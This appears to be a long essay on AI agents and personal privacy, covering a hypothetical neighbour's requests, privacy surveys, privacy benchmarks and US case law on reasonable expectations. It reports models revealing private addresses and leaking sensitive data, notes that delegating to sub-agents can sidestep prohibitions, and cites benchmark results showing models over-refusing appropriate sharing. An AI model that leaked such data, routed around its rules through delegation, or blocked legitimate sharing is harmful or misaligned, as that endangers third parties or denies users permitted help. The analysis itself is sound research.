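In December 2025 the technology outlet Futurism tested whether Grok would reveal the home addresses of private individuals. Its reporters entered 33 people's names, each with the word "address". Grok gave current addresses for ten of them and outdated ones for seven more. It sometimes gave details of other people with the same name. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

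This test was small and one outlet chose the names, so it cannot establish how often Grok would find an arbitrary person. But it does show that xAI's prohibition on violating privacy had not stopped its model from answering. The company can enforce a policy for users only when it catches someone breaking it, and a request with just a name and the word "address" contains little evidence of a violation.

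Wrong answers can also cause harm. If an AI system confuses two people with the same name, an angry stranger may turn up at the door of someone who has not done or published anything. OpenAI's request for citations helps because a user who opens the source may notice that it concerns a different person, but the link also leads the user to whatever else is on the page.

A refusal to answer one blunt question is also weak evidence of how a model behaves as an agent. Chen and colleagues found that models with web search profiled every academic they were asked about. OpenAI publishes tests that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. In March 2026, it reported broad improvement, partly because it had judged older models by newer rules. The tests are meant to cover the whole Spec with a small number of examples, so they can include only a few of the many ways to ask about a neighbour.

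### A new neighbour

Suppose a user tells an AI agent that Ruth Hallam is his new neighbour and names the town. He asks for her work email address, then her home address, and finally for "everything you can find". Hallam works for a firm of surveyors whose website lists its staff and their email addresses.

| Request | What Hallam could expect | What the user could expect | What the publisher could expect |
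| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work email | Strangers will write to her about surveying | The agent will find it as easily as a search engine would | The firm: customers will use its staff page |
| Home address | Friends, delivery companies and some users of the land register will know it | An answer, if he knows that the register is open | The registry: people will look up particular properties |
| "Everything" | Neighbours will gossip, and one or two may search for her name | Anything from a paragraph to a dossier | The newspaper: readers will see its court report as news |

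The agent should give him her work email address. The firm published it so that people outside the firm could write to her, as the estate agents in Plano did. A neighbour's message would be a slightly odd use of the address, but hardly harmful. If the website did not list her address, the agent could offer the firm's general contact details. Guessing the address and sending test messages would repeat the Acme plan, and would send strange emails to anyone whose address the agent guessed by accident.

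While searching, the agent may find the report of Hallam's fine. The user has not asked about the fine, and it has nothing to do with her email address. OpenAI's new section on context covers tool results, so it gives the model a reason to leave the report out.

The request for Hallam's home address is strange, because a man who lives next door to her already knows where she lives. He may have an innocent reason to ask, such as needing the exact house number for a misdelivered parcel, or he may use "neighbour" loosely for someone a few streets away. But a refusal would barely inconvenience an honest neighbour, who can knock on a few doors, while an answer to a liar could lead someone Hallam has avoided for years to her house. The agent can therefore decline without estimating how many such users lie.

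The companies' rules do not all lead to that conclusion as directly. OpenAI's model should decline, because home addresses are among the details withheld in the Acme example. Claude would have to weigh the fact that the register is open against the severity of the possible harm. A model guided only by the law might well answer.

A request for "everything" about Hallam exposes a gap in OpenAI's 2025 rule, which covers private or sensitive information but not combinations of facts. A profile could list her employer, the price of her house, her times in local running races and her sister's name, and still contain nothing most people would call sensitive. The model could treat the whole profile as sensitive, because sensitivity depends partly on context, but none of OpenAI's privacy examples shows a model doing this. OpenAI's separate commitment against mass surveillance would apply to someone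 profiling a town, but hardly to a man asking about one neighbour.

The agent should therefore consider the three requests together. Hallam's work email and home address together reveal where she spends her days and nights. If the user had asked for everything at the start, the agent would have had reason to be more careful about giving out the email, which it can't take back. It could reasonably respond to the last request by summarising Hallam's professional background from her firm's website and declining to compile the rest.

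A user can avoid this scrutiny by asking each question in a new conversation. Even without this tactic, an agent can lose track of the whole task if it hands separate searches to other models. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has addressed the second problem with a new note that models should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action.

### What a stated purpose can change

If the user writes at any point that Hallam reported him to the council and that he wants to teach her a lesson, the agent should stop, and should probably not have given him the email. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule on illicit behaviour, a model should refuse someone who reveals an illicit aim even if it would have given the same information to another user.

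Claiming a good purpose has much less effect than revealing a harmful one. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception to its policies on restricted and sensitive content, so the user could not get Hallam's address by claiming to be a researcher. This asymmetry makes sense because anyone can invent a good purpose, such as delivering a parcel to her, but few people pretend to have a harmful one. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to political persuasion. Its models may not write political arguments tailored to a user's own background, even if the user asks for them, because anyone could pretend to be the person they hoped to manipulate.

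Asking for a reason can even raise the proportion of users who intend harm. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a private person's home address, and ten of them intend harm. When asked for a reason, all ten invent a harmless one, and half of the 990 honest users give up because they find the question intrusive. That leaves 505 users with acceptable reasons. Ten of them intend harm, so the proportion has doubled from 1% to about 2%.

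People often rely on explanations they haven't checked, but they have more ways to test them than a model does. A school secretary who takes a call from someone claiming to be a pupil's uncle can hear him hesitate, ring him back on a number from the school's records, and recognise his voice if he tries again with a different story. A model usually sees only text, and a user whose explanation fails can open a new conversation and try another. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions, or what they will do with an answer.

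An AI agent should decide how far to rely on a user's unchecked purpose by considering what would happen if it were false. If the user says that Hallam has offered to drive his children to school, the agent might tell him about her old fine for driving without insurance. If he were lying, the answer would embarrass her somewhat, but the newspaper had already printed the fact. The agent should be more cautious about sharing her home address, because a lie could put her in danger.

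A purpose that doesn't justify revealing a fact may still help the model find another way to meet the user's need. If the user has Hallam's parcel, he can return it to the delivery company. If he wants to discuss a fence, the agent can help him write a note to put through her door. This also reconciles two parts of OpenAI's 2025 text. In its rule on illicit behaviour, the company tells models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. The model in the mayor example does ask why the user wants to make contact, but it has already refused to give the personal number and asks only so that it can suggest an official channel.

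Sometimes someone other than the model can check a user's purpose. For example, a newspaper knows who its reporters are and could build a research tool that only they can use. However, OpenAI's privacy rule is at root level, so the newspaper could not switch it off. At most, the newspaper could describe the setting and hope the model takes a narrower view of what is private there.

### Who pays for a refusal

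Refusals can harm the people they are supposed to protect. A journalist who finds a private citizen's name in a leaked document should try to reach that person before publishing, and may need an AI system's help. If the system refuses, the person may lose the chance to point out any errors in the document. A work email address or a message through an employer will often be enough, so there is good reason not to treat all contact details alike.

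Tenants have a stronger claim to a home address. A tenant with a leaking ceiling may know only the letting agent's name, and the landlord may be a private individual who runs the business from home. In England, a tenant can make a written demand for the landlord's name and address, which the agent must supply within 21 days. A model with a fixed ban on home addresses would withhold an address the tenant is legally entitled to have, but it could still draft the demand and explain how to search the land register. This takes longer than giving the address directly, but the tenant gets it from a body responsible for its accuracy. A stranger who invents a tenancy would learn from the model only what he could have found in a library.

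Stalking is the hardest case, because both people may ask the same question. A woman who has left a violent partner might ask whether he has moved to her new town, and he might ask whether she lives there. A model that answers her would also have to answer him, which could get her killed. If it refuses, she has to rely on the police and victim support services, which may be slow or may not believe her. The model can still help her in other ways, such as by preparing an application for a protective order or finding the websites that list her own address.

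Refusals achieve little when the answer is easy to find elsewhere. If a people-search website lists an address on its first page, a model that declines to repeat it delays a stalker or an honest user by only a minute. When the address is harder to find, refusing does more to protect the resident but also more to hinder honest users. Many addresses are obscure by chance, but some are obscure because their residents have worked to keep them so. An agent that can locate someone only by piecing together clues is therefore more likely than usual to be looking for a person who is hiding, which is a further reason to refuse.

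## What do people actually expect, and can a model predict it?

A developer is guessing when they decide that Ruth Hallam would expect strangers to find her work email but not her home address. Surveys can replace some of that guesswork with evidence of what people believe and what they object to. If a language model could predict the survey answers, it could also predict people's expectations about facts and questioners that no survey covered.

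### Courts and the public

In 1993 Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked 217 people, many of them students, to rate how intrusive they found 50 methods of police investigation, and compared the ratings with Supreme Court rulings. The ratings often differed from the judges' guesses about public opinion. People thought it highly intrusive, for instance, for police to read someone's bank records, which the third-party doctrine leaves unprotected. Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) write in *Katz's Imperfect Circle* that later studies confirmed such gaps between courts and the public.

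The gap counts as a mistake by judges only if they are trying to describe public opinion. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) describes the courts' traditional approach to the second part of Harlan's test as normative. A judge who takes that approach can accept the survey and still rule against the majority of respondents. Ratings of intrusiveness also don't measure expectations directly. Most airline passengers expect a bag search, and many presumably find it intrusive anyway.

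### Who supplies a public record

Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum studied something closer to Hallam's case. They asked people about information often found in American public records, such as whether someone is married, has a criminal record or owns property. Participants rated short scenarios that varied in who received the information (an employer, a bank or a friend, for example) and who supplied it. The supplier could be the person described, a government source or a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal information). Their summary appears in *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017), a digest from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

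Participants' judgments depended heavily on who supplied the information. They objected to every scenario in which a data broker supplied it, even though the same information was in public records. They also considered it wrong to look up someone's marital status in some circumstances, even though they thought it was easy to find.

These answers count against the view that a public fact may be used for any purpose. We can infer less from them about AI systems. An agent that reports the price of Hallam's house resembles a data broker in that it comes between the register and the person asking, and Hallam has no dealings with it. But people might see it as more like a search engine or a librarian, in which case their dislike of brokers would not extend to it.

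### Public posts in research and AI training

In July 2016, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users about academic research on tweets. Their main results come from 268 people with public accounts, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small paid tasks. About 61% had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets.

Participants were less comfortable with research that used more of their own tweets. About a fifth felt uncomfortable with research on tweets in general, 27% with research that used one of their own tweets, and almost half with research that used their entire Twitter history. Each tweet in that history was as public as the single one, so many people seem to object to aggregating their tweets even when they accept the use of one.

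The survey also shows that the descriptive and normative readings can give different answers for the same person. About 57% of participants believed that researchers were allowed to use tweets without permission, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to. Those figures add up to 122%, so at least 22% of participants must have objected to a practice they knew or assumed the rules allowed.

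Most participants did not object to the research itself. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would agree and only 14% would refuse. The rest said it would depend.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found stronger opposition to AI training. In 2025 they asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI whether companies should be able to train models on public data without explicit consent. Of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners.

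The 90% figure comes from a sample that does not represent any country's population, because Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people fill in each other's surveys. They also asked about the consent of copyright holders. The newspaper presumably holds the copyright in the report of Hallam's fine, and someone who wants AI companies to pay newspapers may have no opinion about the consent of the people newspapers describe. The volunteers who read their own dossiers were much more divided about AI searches for people.

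### Country, age and familiarity

Loakman and Lin's participants came mostly from Europe, and the researchers did not compare countries or age groups because the sample was too uneven. About 93% of Fiesler and Proferes's participants were in the United States.

Expectations can differ greatly by nationality. In *Apps Against the Spread* (2021), Utz and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Germany, the United States and China about phone apps for managing the COVID-19 pandemic. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in the United States. Chinese participants preferred apps that collected personalised data, while Germans and Americans preferred anonymity. Health apps in an emergency are very different from old driving fines, so the study does not show what people in Shanghai or Berlin would think of an AI system that answered the question about Hallam. But it gives a developer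 with users in both cities a reason not to rely on American answers.

The effect of age is harder to predict than people often assume. In Martin and Nissenbaum's study of public records, participants under 35 were more critical than older participants of getting information from data brokers and online government records instead of asking the person directly.

In Loakman and Lin's survey, AI practitioners, who know more about the technology, were nearly eight times as likely as the public to favour training without consent. They also have more to gain from it, so the comparison doesn't show that the public would accept such training if it understood AI better. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it burdensome to track down rights holders, and that faster development may help their careers.

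### Varying the details

Answers to general questions about privacy are hard to interpret because each participant imagines different details. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2015) found that people's ratings of how sensitive information is, and of how much its use concerns them, depend heavily on the context and on how the information is used.

In a factorial vignette survey, researchers write a short scenario with gaps, fill in the details in different ways and compare participants' ratings. In the simplest design, two scenarios differ in only one detail. Half the participants might read that an AI system told a neighbour about Hallam's fine, and the other half that it told an employer. If the researchers assign people to the two scenarios at random, a large difference between the average ratings is almost certainly due to the change of recipient.

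Scenarios with many gaps have too many versions for anyone to test in pairs. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users in 2025 how they would feel about someone sharing their own conversations with the chatbot. Each vignette had seven gaps:

- who received the conversations
- where the recipient was based
- what the recipient wanted them for
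- which conversations it received
- whether the user had consented or at least knew
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed identifying details.

The options allow 10,080 different vignettes. Each participant rated 30 of them on a scale from 0 to 100. Every gap was filled at random, so the elements varied independently. A statistical model could therefore estimate the effect of each one while controlling for the others and for some participants' habit of giving high or low ratings.

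The average appropriateness rating was 37.6. Collecting data without telling users lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Not removing identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by a little over 1. The study found no detectable difference in ratings between a hospital and an insurance company as the recipient, or between research on AI's risks and advertising as the purpose.

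That result fits poorly with contextual integrity, which counts the recipient among its five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may think sharing chatbot conversations is wrong whoever receives them. People rating 30 similar paragraphs may also focus on what is easiest to judge, such as whether anyone asked them. In either case, the result may not extend to public records, where Martin and Nissenbaum found that it matters who supplies the information.

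By the model's estimates, consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details together raise a rating from about 34 to 41, which is still on the disapproving side of the scale. Participants also tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private. In a purely descriptive sense, then, they had little expectation of privacy, even though they clearly disapproved of the sharing.

A survey can also vary the participant's role. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) included scenarios in which someone else's AI assistant shares the participant's information, and others in which the participant receives information through such an assistant. This matters for questions about neighbours because a person might welcome an answer about someone else but resent a similar one about themselves.

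### What a majority can hide

Ratings in the chatbot study had a standard deviation of 31 points, which is a very wide spread on a 100-point scale. An average or a majority can hide differences like these. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people whether an AI system should give out a home address that appears in an open register, and 200 of them have at some time needed to hide from someone.

| Group | People | Approve |
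| --- | --- | --- |
| Never needed to hide | 800 | 600 (75%) |
| Have needed to hide | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 620 (62%) |

The developer could truthfully report that 62% of people approve. But among people who have needed to hide, nine in ten object, and this group would probably suffer most of the harm. The developer won't learn that they object unless the survey asks about people's history. Without that question, a larger sample would only measure the 62% more precisely.

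However, the people with the most at stake are not always right. Ministers would probably object more than anyone else to reporters looking up who owns their houses. When there is a split like this one, a developer needs to find out why the minority objects and judge whether the reason is good. Fear of a violent former partner is a much better reason than fear of being exposed for taking bribes.

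### Can a model infer the norms?

In 2023, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published ConfAIde, an early test of models' privacy judgement. Some of its questions used short vignettes modelled on Martin and Nissenbaum's, so the researchers could compare models' ratings with people's. Others told a story in which one character knows a sensitive fact about a second and has a reason to tell a third. In situations where people would have kept private information to themselves, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, though both models are long out of date.

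The right answer in all 270 stories was to keep the secret, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* by writing a counterpart to each story, in which sharing is appropriate. They did the same for the 493 scenarios in PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark. Then they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether it would be okay to share the information.

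All three models were too cautious. Gemini blocked sharing in about 153 of the 493 PrivacyLens scenarios where it was appropriate, and allowed it in about 53 of the 493 where it was inappropriate. With an added sentence telling it to consider privacy norms, Gemini allowed inappropriate sharing in only about 19 scenarios but blocked appropriate sharing in about 293.

The same sentence had an even stronger effect on Claude. In the ConfAIde stories, Claude's approval of appropriate flows fell from 75% to 33%, although it had hardly ever approved inappropriate ones even without the sentence. Telling models to share as much as possible while respecting privacy increased approval of appropriate flows in only two of six tests. Rephrasing the question changed a combined score for both kinds of mistake by up to 9.8 points.

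Developers have replaced these models too, so their successors may well do better. But Yi and colleagues trace many of the errors to missing information, which a more capable model would also lack. In one scenario, an insurance agent is about to send a coworker her clients' insurance information in a private Slack message. The benchmark counts this as inappropriate, but Gemini approved it on the assumption that the company had secured the channel and that coworkers normally share such details. If so, Gemini's answer is reasonable. The scenario does not specify whether the coworker needs the information or is allowed to see it, so a person would have to guess too.

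The researchers then used a language model to add details to the scenarios, imitating an agent that asks its user a question or checks a database. When the added details covered points that models had been making assumptions about, the share of approvals that were correct rose by up to 13.3%, and the share of appropriate flows that models approved rose by up to 22.3%. In one version of the experiment, the model that wrote the details knew the right answer, so the details may have revealed it.

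The experiment also assumed that any extra information was true. An assistant can usually rely on what its own user says about a coworker's role, but an agent cannot rely on what Hallam's neighbour says about why he wants her address. Both benchmarks concern secrets and other sensitive details, so a model that recognises when to keep a friend's diagnosis private may still have trouble with a fine that a newspaper has already reported.

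Models can also be better at answering questions about privacy than at protecting it while they carry out tasks, as Yijia Shao and colleagues found when they introduced PrivacyLens. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Meta's Llama 3 in 39%.

### Are these tests measuring norms?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that such tests are presented as applying contextual integrity but leave out much of the theory. They reviewed nine works on language models, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. Eight defined privacy more narrowly than as appropriate flow, for example as keeping sensitive data secret or obeying a statute. All nine used laws, general rules or people's preferences in place of norms, and none applied the theory's second, evaluative stage.

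Their main argument is that a preference is different from a norm. American doctors must report certain diseases to the health authorities. Patients might rate this as inappropriate because it breaks confidentiality, but it serves the purposes of health care. A benchmark that treated patients' ratings as correct would penalise a model for approving the report. Laws are also unreliable substitutes for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

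Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticise how researchers built the tests. ConfAIde's vignettes left out some of the five parameters. Martin and Nissenbaum had also left some out, but deliberately, to keep their vignettes readable. They wanted to measure individual preferences so that they could compare their results with older surveys. One of the other benchmarks relied on eight people's ratings, and another used ratings from some of its own researchers. Models also tend to favour answers in certain positions, such as the first option in a list. If the first option is "appropriate", a model that favours the first option will choose it even for a flow that it would reject if the options came in a different order.

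Some of these problems have practical solutions. Researchers can specify all five parameters, put each question to a model in several wordings and orders, and count an answer only if most versions produce it. Yi and colleagues tested different wordings and included both appropriate and inappropriate flows, but they still relied largely on the earlier benchmarks for the right answers. Researchers can also claim less, since a test of whether models agree with a survey or a statute is useful as long as nobody presents it as a test of whether models respect privacy.

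Establishing what the norms are is harder. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu propose discussions among academics, officials and people from industry, who would apply the theory's second stage to disputed flows. For the newsletter about Daniel Osei's race, that might mean asking parents, teachers and the swimming club whether an AI agent may repeat the item to another family at the school, to a local reporter or to a stranger, and why. If they agreed after hearing each other's reasons, the researchers could use the case to test models. If they still disagreed, marking either answer wrong would make little sense, but the researchers could test whether a model identifies what is in dispute.

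A test like this would be slow to build and would cover few cases. Its results would also depend on who took part. Loakman and Lin found practitioners much more willing than the public to accept training without consent, so a panel of academics, officials and industry staff might approve information flows that the people described in the data would reject.

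## Do reasonable expectations weaken as AI becomes more capable?

A survey records what people expected when they answered it. In 2020 Ruth Hallam could reasonably have assumed that no neighbour would bother to look up the newspaper's report of her fine. Now that an AI agent can profile a stranger for a few dollars, the same assumption would be naive. If telling her neighbour about the fine is acceptable whenever she could have expected it, the spread of such agents has made it more acceptable, even though nobody consulted her and the fine is no more relevant to him than before.

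This is the circularity objection to reasonable-expectation reasoning. Expectations are meant to determine which practices are allowed, but practices also shape expectations, so whoever changes the practice can change the rule. The objection long predates today's AI and has mostly concerned courts. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz list judges and scholars with very different views who have raised it. One is Richard Posner, who wrote in 1979 that whether someone expects privacy "will depend on what the legal rule is".

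The reasoning can be circular in two ways. First, judges may call an expectation legitimate simply because earlier rulings protected it. The Supreme Court addressed this danger in *Rakas*, the case with the burglar in the summer cabin, writing that legitimacy must come from outside the Fourth Amendment, for example from property law or from understandings that society shares. Second, if people learn those understandings from the courts, a judge who relies on them is indirectly relying on the courts' own rulings. With AI, people may learn these understandings from the companies whose conduct is in dispute.

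### A government that announces surveillance

The best-known example comes from the law professor Anthony Amsterdam. In *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment* (1974), he imagined a government announcing on television every half hour that it was placing everyone under comprehensive electronic surveillance. Viewers would soon stop expecting privacy. If constitutional protection depended on their actual expectations, the government could remove it by making these announcements. Amsterdam concluded that actual expectations had no place in the test for protection. He wanted judges to consider whether people would have enough privacy and freedom for a free and open society if the police could use a surveillance method without constitutional limits.

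Five years later the Supreme Court used a similar example in a footnote to *Smith v. Maryland*, which held that callers had no protected interest in the numbers they dialled. If the government announced on national television that officers could now enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy at home. The Court wrote that this would not matter, because improper influences would have "conditioned" their expectations, and that in such a case "a normative inquiry would be proper".

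The footnote deals well with an outrageous announcement but is less useful when the influence is ordinary, because a judge must first decide which influences are improper, and that is already a normative judgment. Elsewhere in *Smith*, for example, the majority reasoned that callers could not expect privacy in the numbers they dialled partly because they saw long-distance calls listed on their monthly bills. The telephone company's billing practice had shaped that expectation, and the majority relied on it without asking whether that influence was proper.

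Companies often notify users about how their data may be used. Such a notice can lower the privacy a lawyer thinks people should expect without much changing what they actually expect. In the EDPB's examples, scraping is more expected when a platform has warned its users about it. Justice Alito's dissent in *Chatrie*, the 2026 case about Google's location records, relied partly on the fact that Google had told users it might share their location with the police. The Supreme Court majority pointed out that when Google prompted people to switch the service on, it did not tell them how often or how precisely it would record their location.

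### When the device becomes common

In 1992 a federal agent in Oregon pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house, looking for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The US Supreme Court held five to four in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that this was a search. (Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a similar case, *Tessling*, three years later.) Justice Scalia's majority opinion limited the holding to technology that is "not in general public use", which seems to leave the home less protected once enough people own the device.

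Justice Stevens, dissenting, called that criterion "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy would probably grow as intrusive equipment became easier to get. Scalia replied that Stevens's quarrel was with precedent, since an earlier decision had allowed police to look into a backyard from an aircraft partly because private and commercial flights were routine. Thermal cameras that attach to a phone now cost a few hundred dollars. If the criterion is read literally, the protection that Kyllo won could end once enough people buy them.

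Hallam has more to worry about than she did in 2020, mainly because anyone can now have a profile of her made cheaply. But AI agents with web search are already in general public use, so a developer who applied Scalia's phrase to them would conclude that the profile is unobjectionable because anyone can get one.

A technology's popularity can also count in favour of protection, as it did in *Chatrie*. The government argued that people had freely chosen to share their movements with Google, since only about a third of account holders had switched on the location service. It conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80% had. On that argument, people get more protection when they use a popular service because they can hardly avoid it. In *Kyllo*, the relevant technology was the watcher's device, and popularity reduced protection. AI can be common among both the watchers and the people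 they watch. Hallam may need online services to do her job, while her neighbour has an agent that searches what those services reveal.

Justice Kagan declined to make protection depend on how many people use a technology. She asked whether users would lose their rights if a popular feature went out of fashion, and what would follow if nearly everyone in one age group used a service that others ignored. She also wrote that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could withhold from the government. Alito's dissent, by contrast, lists a technology's prevalence among the factors that courts have considered.

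### A model of gradual drift

An AI company can change what people expect by releasing a series of features, each slightly more intrusive than the last, without ever making a shocking announcement. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how far this could go, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose we score intrusiveness from 0, where nobody uses a person's information, to 1, where anyone can get a complete profile on request. People's expectation is the score of the most intrusive use they think likely, so a higher number means they expect less privacy. A developer may exceed the current expectation by up to 0.1, perhaps because nobody can measure expectations exactly and a small surprise seems harmless. After each round, people get used to what they have seen, and their expectation moves halfway towards the developer's practice.

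Suppose the expectation starts at 0.2. In the first round the developer goes to 0.3, and the expectation rises to 0.25. In the second the developer goes to 0.35, and the expectation rises to 0.3. If the developer always goes to the limit, the expectation rises by 0.05 each round, so after *n* rounds it is 0.2 + 0.05*n*, until the developer's use reaches the top of the scale in the fifteenth round. After ten rounds the expectation is 0.7. A use of 0.7, which the rule would have forbidden at the start, became permissible in the ninth round, even though no use went more than 0.1 beyond what people expected at the time.

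The result depends on what the limit is tied to and on what other companies do. In the last two rows of the table, other companies ignore the limit and operate at 0.8, and people adjust to the most intrusive practice they see.

| The developer's limit | Other companies | Expectation after ten rounds | Developer's limit in round 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current expectation plus 0.1 | No more intrusive | 0.70 | 0.80 |
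| Starting expectation plus 0.1 | No more intrusive | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Current expectation, no tolerance | No more intrusive | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Current expectation, no tolerance | At 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Starting expectation plus 0.1 | At 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Tying the limit to the starting value stops the drift at 0.3. Removing the tolerance keeps everything at 0.2, but a developer who may never exceed current expectations must also refuse every beneficial use that nobody foresaw, such as the study of how school newsletters praise girls and boys for sport.

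Removing the tolerance fails altogether when other companies ignore the limit, because the expectation rises to 0.5 after one round, 0.65 after two and nearly 0.73 after three. A cautious developer that has never surprised anyone soon has permission to do almost everything its least cautious competitors do. A limit tied to the starting value still restrains that developer, as the last row shows. But people's expectations still change, and a user who wants a profile of Hallam can buy one elsewhere.

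The model assumes that people's expectations respond to what companies do, and the result depends heavily on how quickly they respond. There would be no drift if expectations stayed fixed, and if they moved only a tenth of the way towards practice each round, they would take 50 rounds to reach 0.7.

People also have to know about a practice before they can get used to it. Google received its first geofence warrant, a demand for data on every phone near a crime scene, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Justice Kagan noted that most users did not know their data was used this way, so the warrants can hardly have changed what they expected. A practice therefore lowers expectations more when it is public than when it is secret. Kugler and Strahilevitz describe the worry that a government wanting to escape constitutional limits only has to "move incrementally and publicize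 what it is doing".

### Before and after a famous ruling

Kugler and Strahilevitz used *Riley v. California* to test whether the law changes people's expectations. In that case, decided on 25 June 2014, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was more likely than most privacy decisions to change what the public expected, because it surprised lawyers, all nine justices agreed on the result, and two of the three main American television networks led their evening news with it.

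The researchers surveyed about 700 Americans two weeks before the ruling, 750 a week after it, 1,400 a year later, and 1,300 the year after that, with a separate sample each time. Participants imagined someone under arrest and considered eight ways of searching the person's phone, such as reading the list of recent calls or opening Facebook messages. For each one, they rated whether the arrested person would reasonably expect it and said whether police could do it without a warrant.

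| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation of privacy in the phone (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Had heard of the ruling | n/a | 40% | 21% | 22% |

Expectations of privacy rose slightly after the ruling and then fell back. They rose only among people who had heard of it. A week after the ruling, this group averaged 3.19, compared with 2.88 for the rest. Even in this group, expectations about related matters, such as tracking a car by GPS, did not rise. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that the public's expectations are much more stable than judges assume, and that courts can therefore use surveys to check their own guesses.

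This is good evidence against a fast feedback loop between court rulings and public opinion, but it bears less directly on AI. *Riley* gave people more privacy, and they might respond differently to losing some, as the researchers acknowledge. Two years is also too short to rule out a change over decades. Most importantly, the study measured the effect of a ruling that few people will ever experience firsthand. The drift model is about practice, and someone who uses an AI agent every week learns what it can do more directly than people learn about a court ruling from the news.

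Some of the study's other results look more like drift. Participants rated whether various kinds of surveillance would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. Between the first survey and the last, the average rating fell from 4.03 to 3.75 for remotely switching on a laptop's webcam, and from 2.67 to 2.47 for facial recognition at a sports event. *Riley* cannot explain these declines, because a ruling that protected privacy would be expected to raise the ratings, and they had not begun to fall a week after it. People may have become more used to such technology, or news about terrorism may have made them more willing to tolerate it. The study was not designed to test these explanations. The declines are modest, but a developer might rely on expectations of this sort.

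The researchers also found that surveys can easily produce an apparent change in expectations by accident. At the end of each survey after the ruling, they told participants about *Riley* and repeated the phone questions. Among people who had not heard of the case, the expectation score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, many times the effect of the ruling itself. A company that describes its new AI product in a survey and then measures what people expect could get a similar increase and mistake it for a lasting change in public opinion.

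In *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, Donelson (2021) replies that the evidence from *Riley* answers too narrow a version of the objection. He thinks the real danger is that courts will deny protection because expectations have been improperly reduced, whether by a court ruling or by something else. This version fits AI better, since companies and users do most of the reducing. To prevent this, Donelson would drop the first part of the *Katz* test, which asks whether the person actually expected privacy. But that part has rarely decided a case, and a judge who applies the second part by looking at what most people now believe would bring the same problem back.

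### When new technology leads people to demand more

People sometimes respond to an intrusive practice by demanding protection, and they have done so repeatedly in American law. In the drift model, they get used to the practice instead.

Portable cameras are an early example of privacy protection growing as a technology spread. In 1890, two years after the first Kodak went on sale, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy*, which complained about instantaneous photographs and newspapers that printed gossip. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without her consent. Many people were outraged, and the next year the state's legislators banned the use of a person's name or picture in advertising without consent.

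Congress reacted similarly to the rulings behind the third-party doctrine. Two years after the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional interest in their records, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restored some protection. In 1986 Congress required police to get a court order before recording the numbers someone dials, which *Smith* had allowed them to do without one. The new safeguards were weaker than a warrant requirement, but legislators did not treat the rulings as proof that the public had given up on privacy.

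The smartphone is a stronger counterexample. The share of American adults who owned one rose from 56% in 2013 to 91% in 2025, according to surveys cited in *Chatrie*. The Supreme Court extended protection to a phone's contents in 2014, to the phone company's location records in 2018 and to two hours of Google's location records in 2026. Geofence requests had grown from nothing to 11,000 a year, but in July 2025, before the Court ruled on them, Google moved the location records onto users' own devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for those records.

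Repeated surveys about AI give some support to the same pattern, though they measure general feelings rather than expectations about public information. In 2021, 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The figure was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. People became much more familiar with AI over those four years, but not more relaxed about it. They may have been worrying about jobs or misinformation, so the figures cannot show whether Hallam's neighbours have become more protective of their old newspaper reports.

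Historical examples also over-represent successful resistance, because campaigns that produce laws are better recorded than practices people slowly stop noticing. The EU banned scraping faces for recognition databases after Clearview had made the practice notorious. People have much less to organise against when an AI agent adds an old court report to an answer about a neighbour, especially if the neighbour never finds out.

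### Restoring an earlier balance

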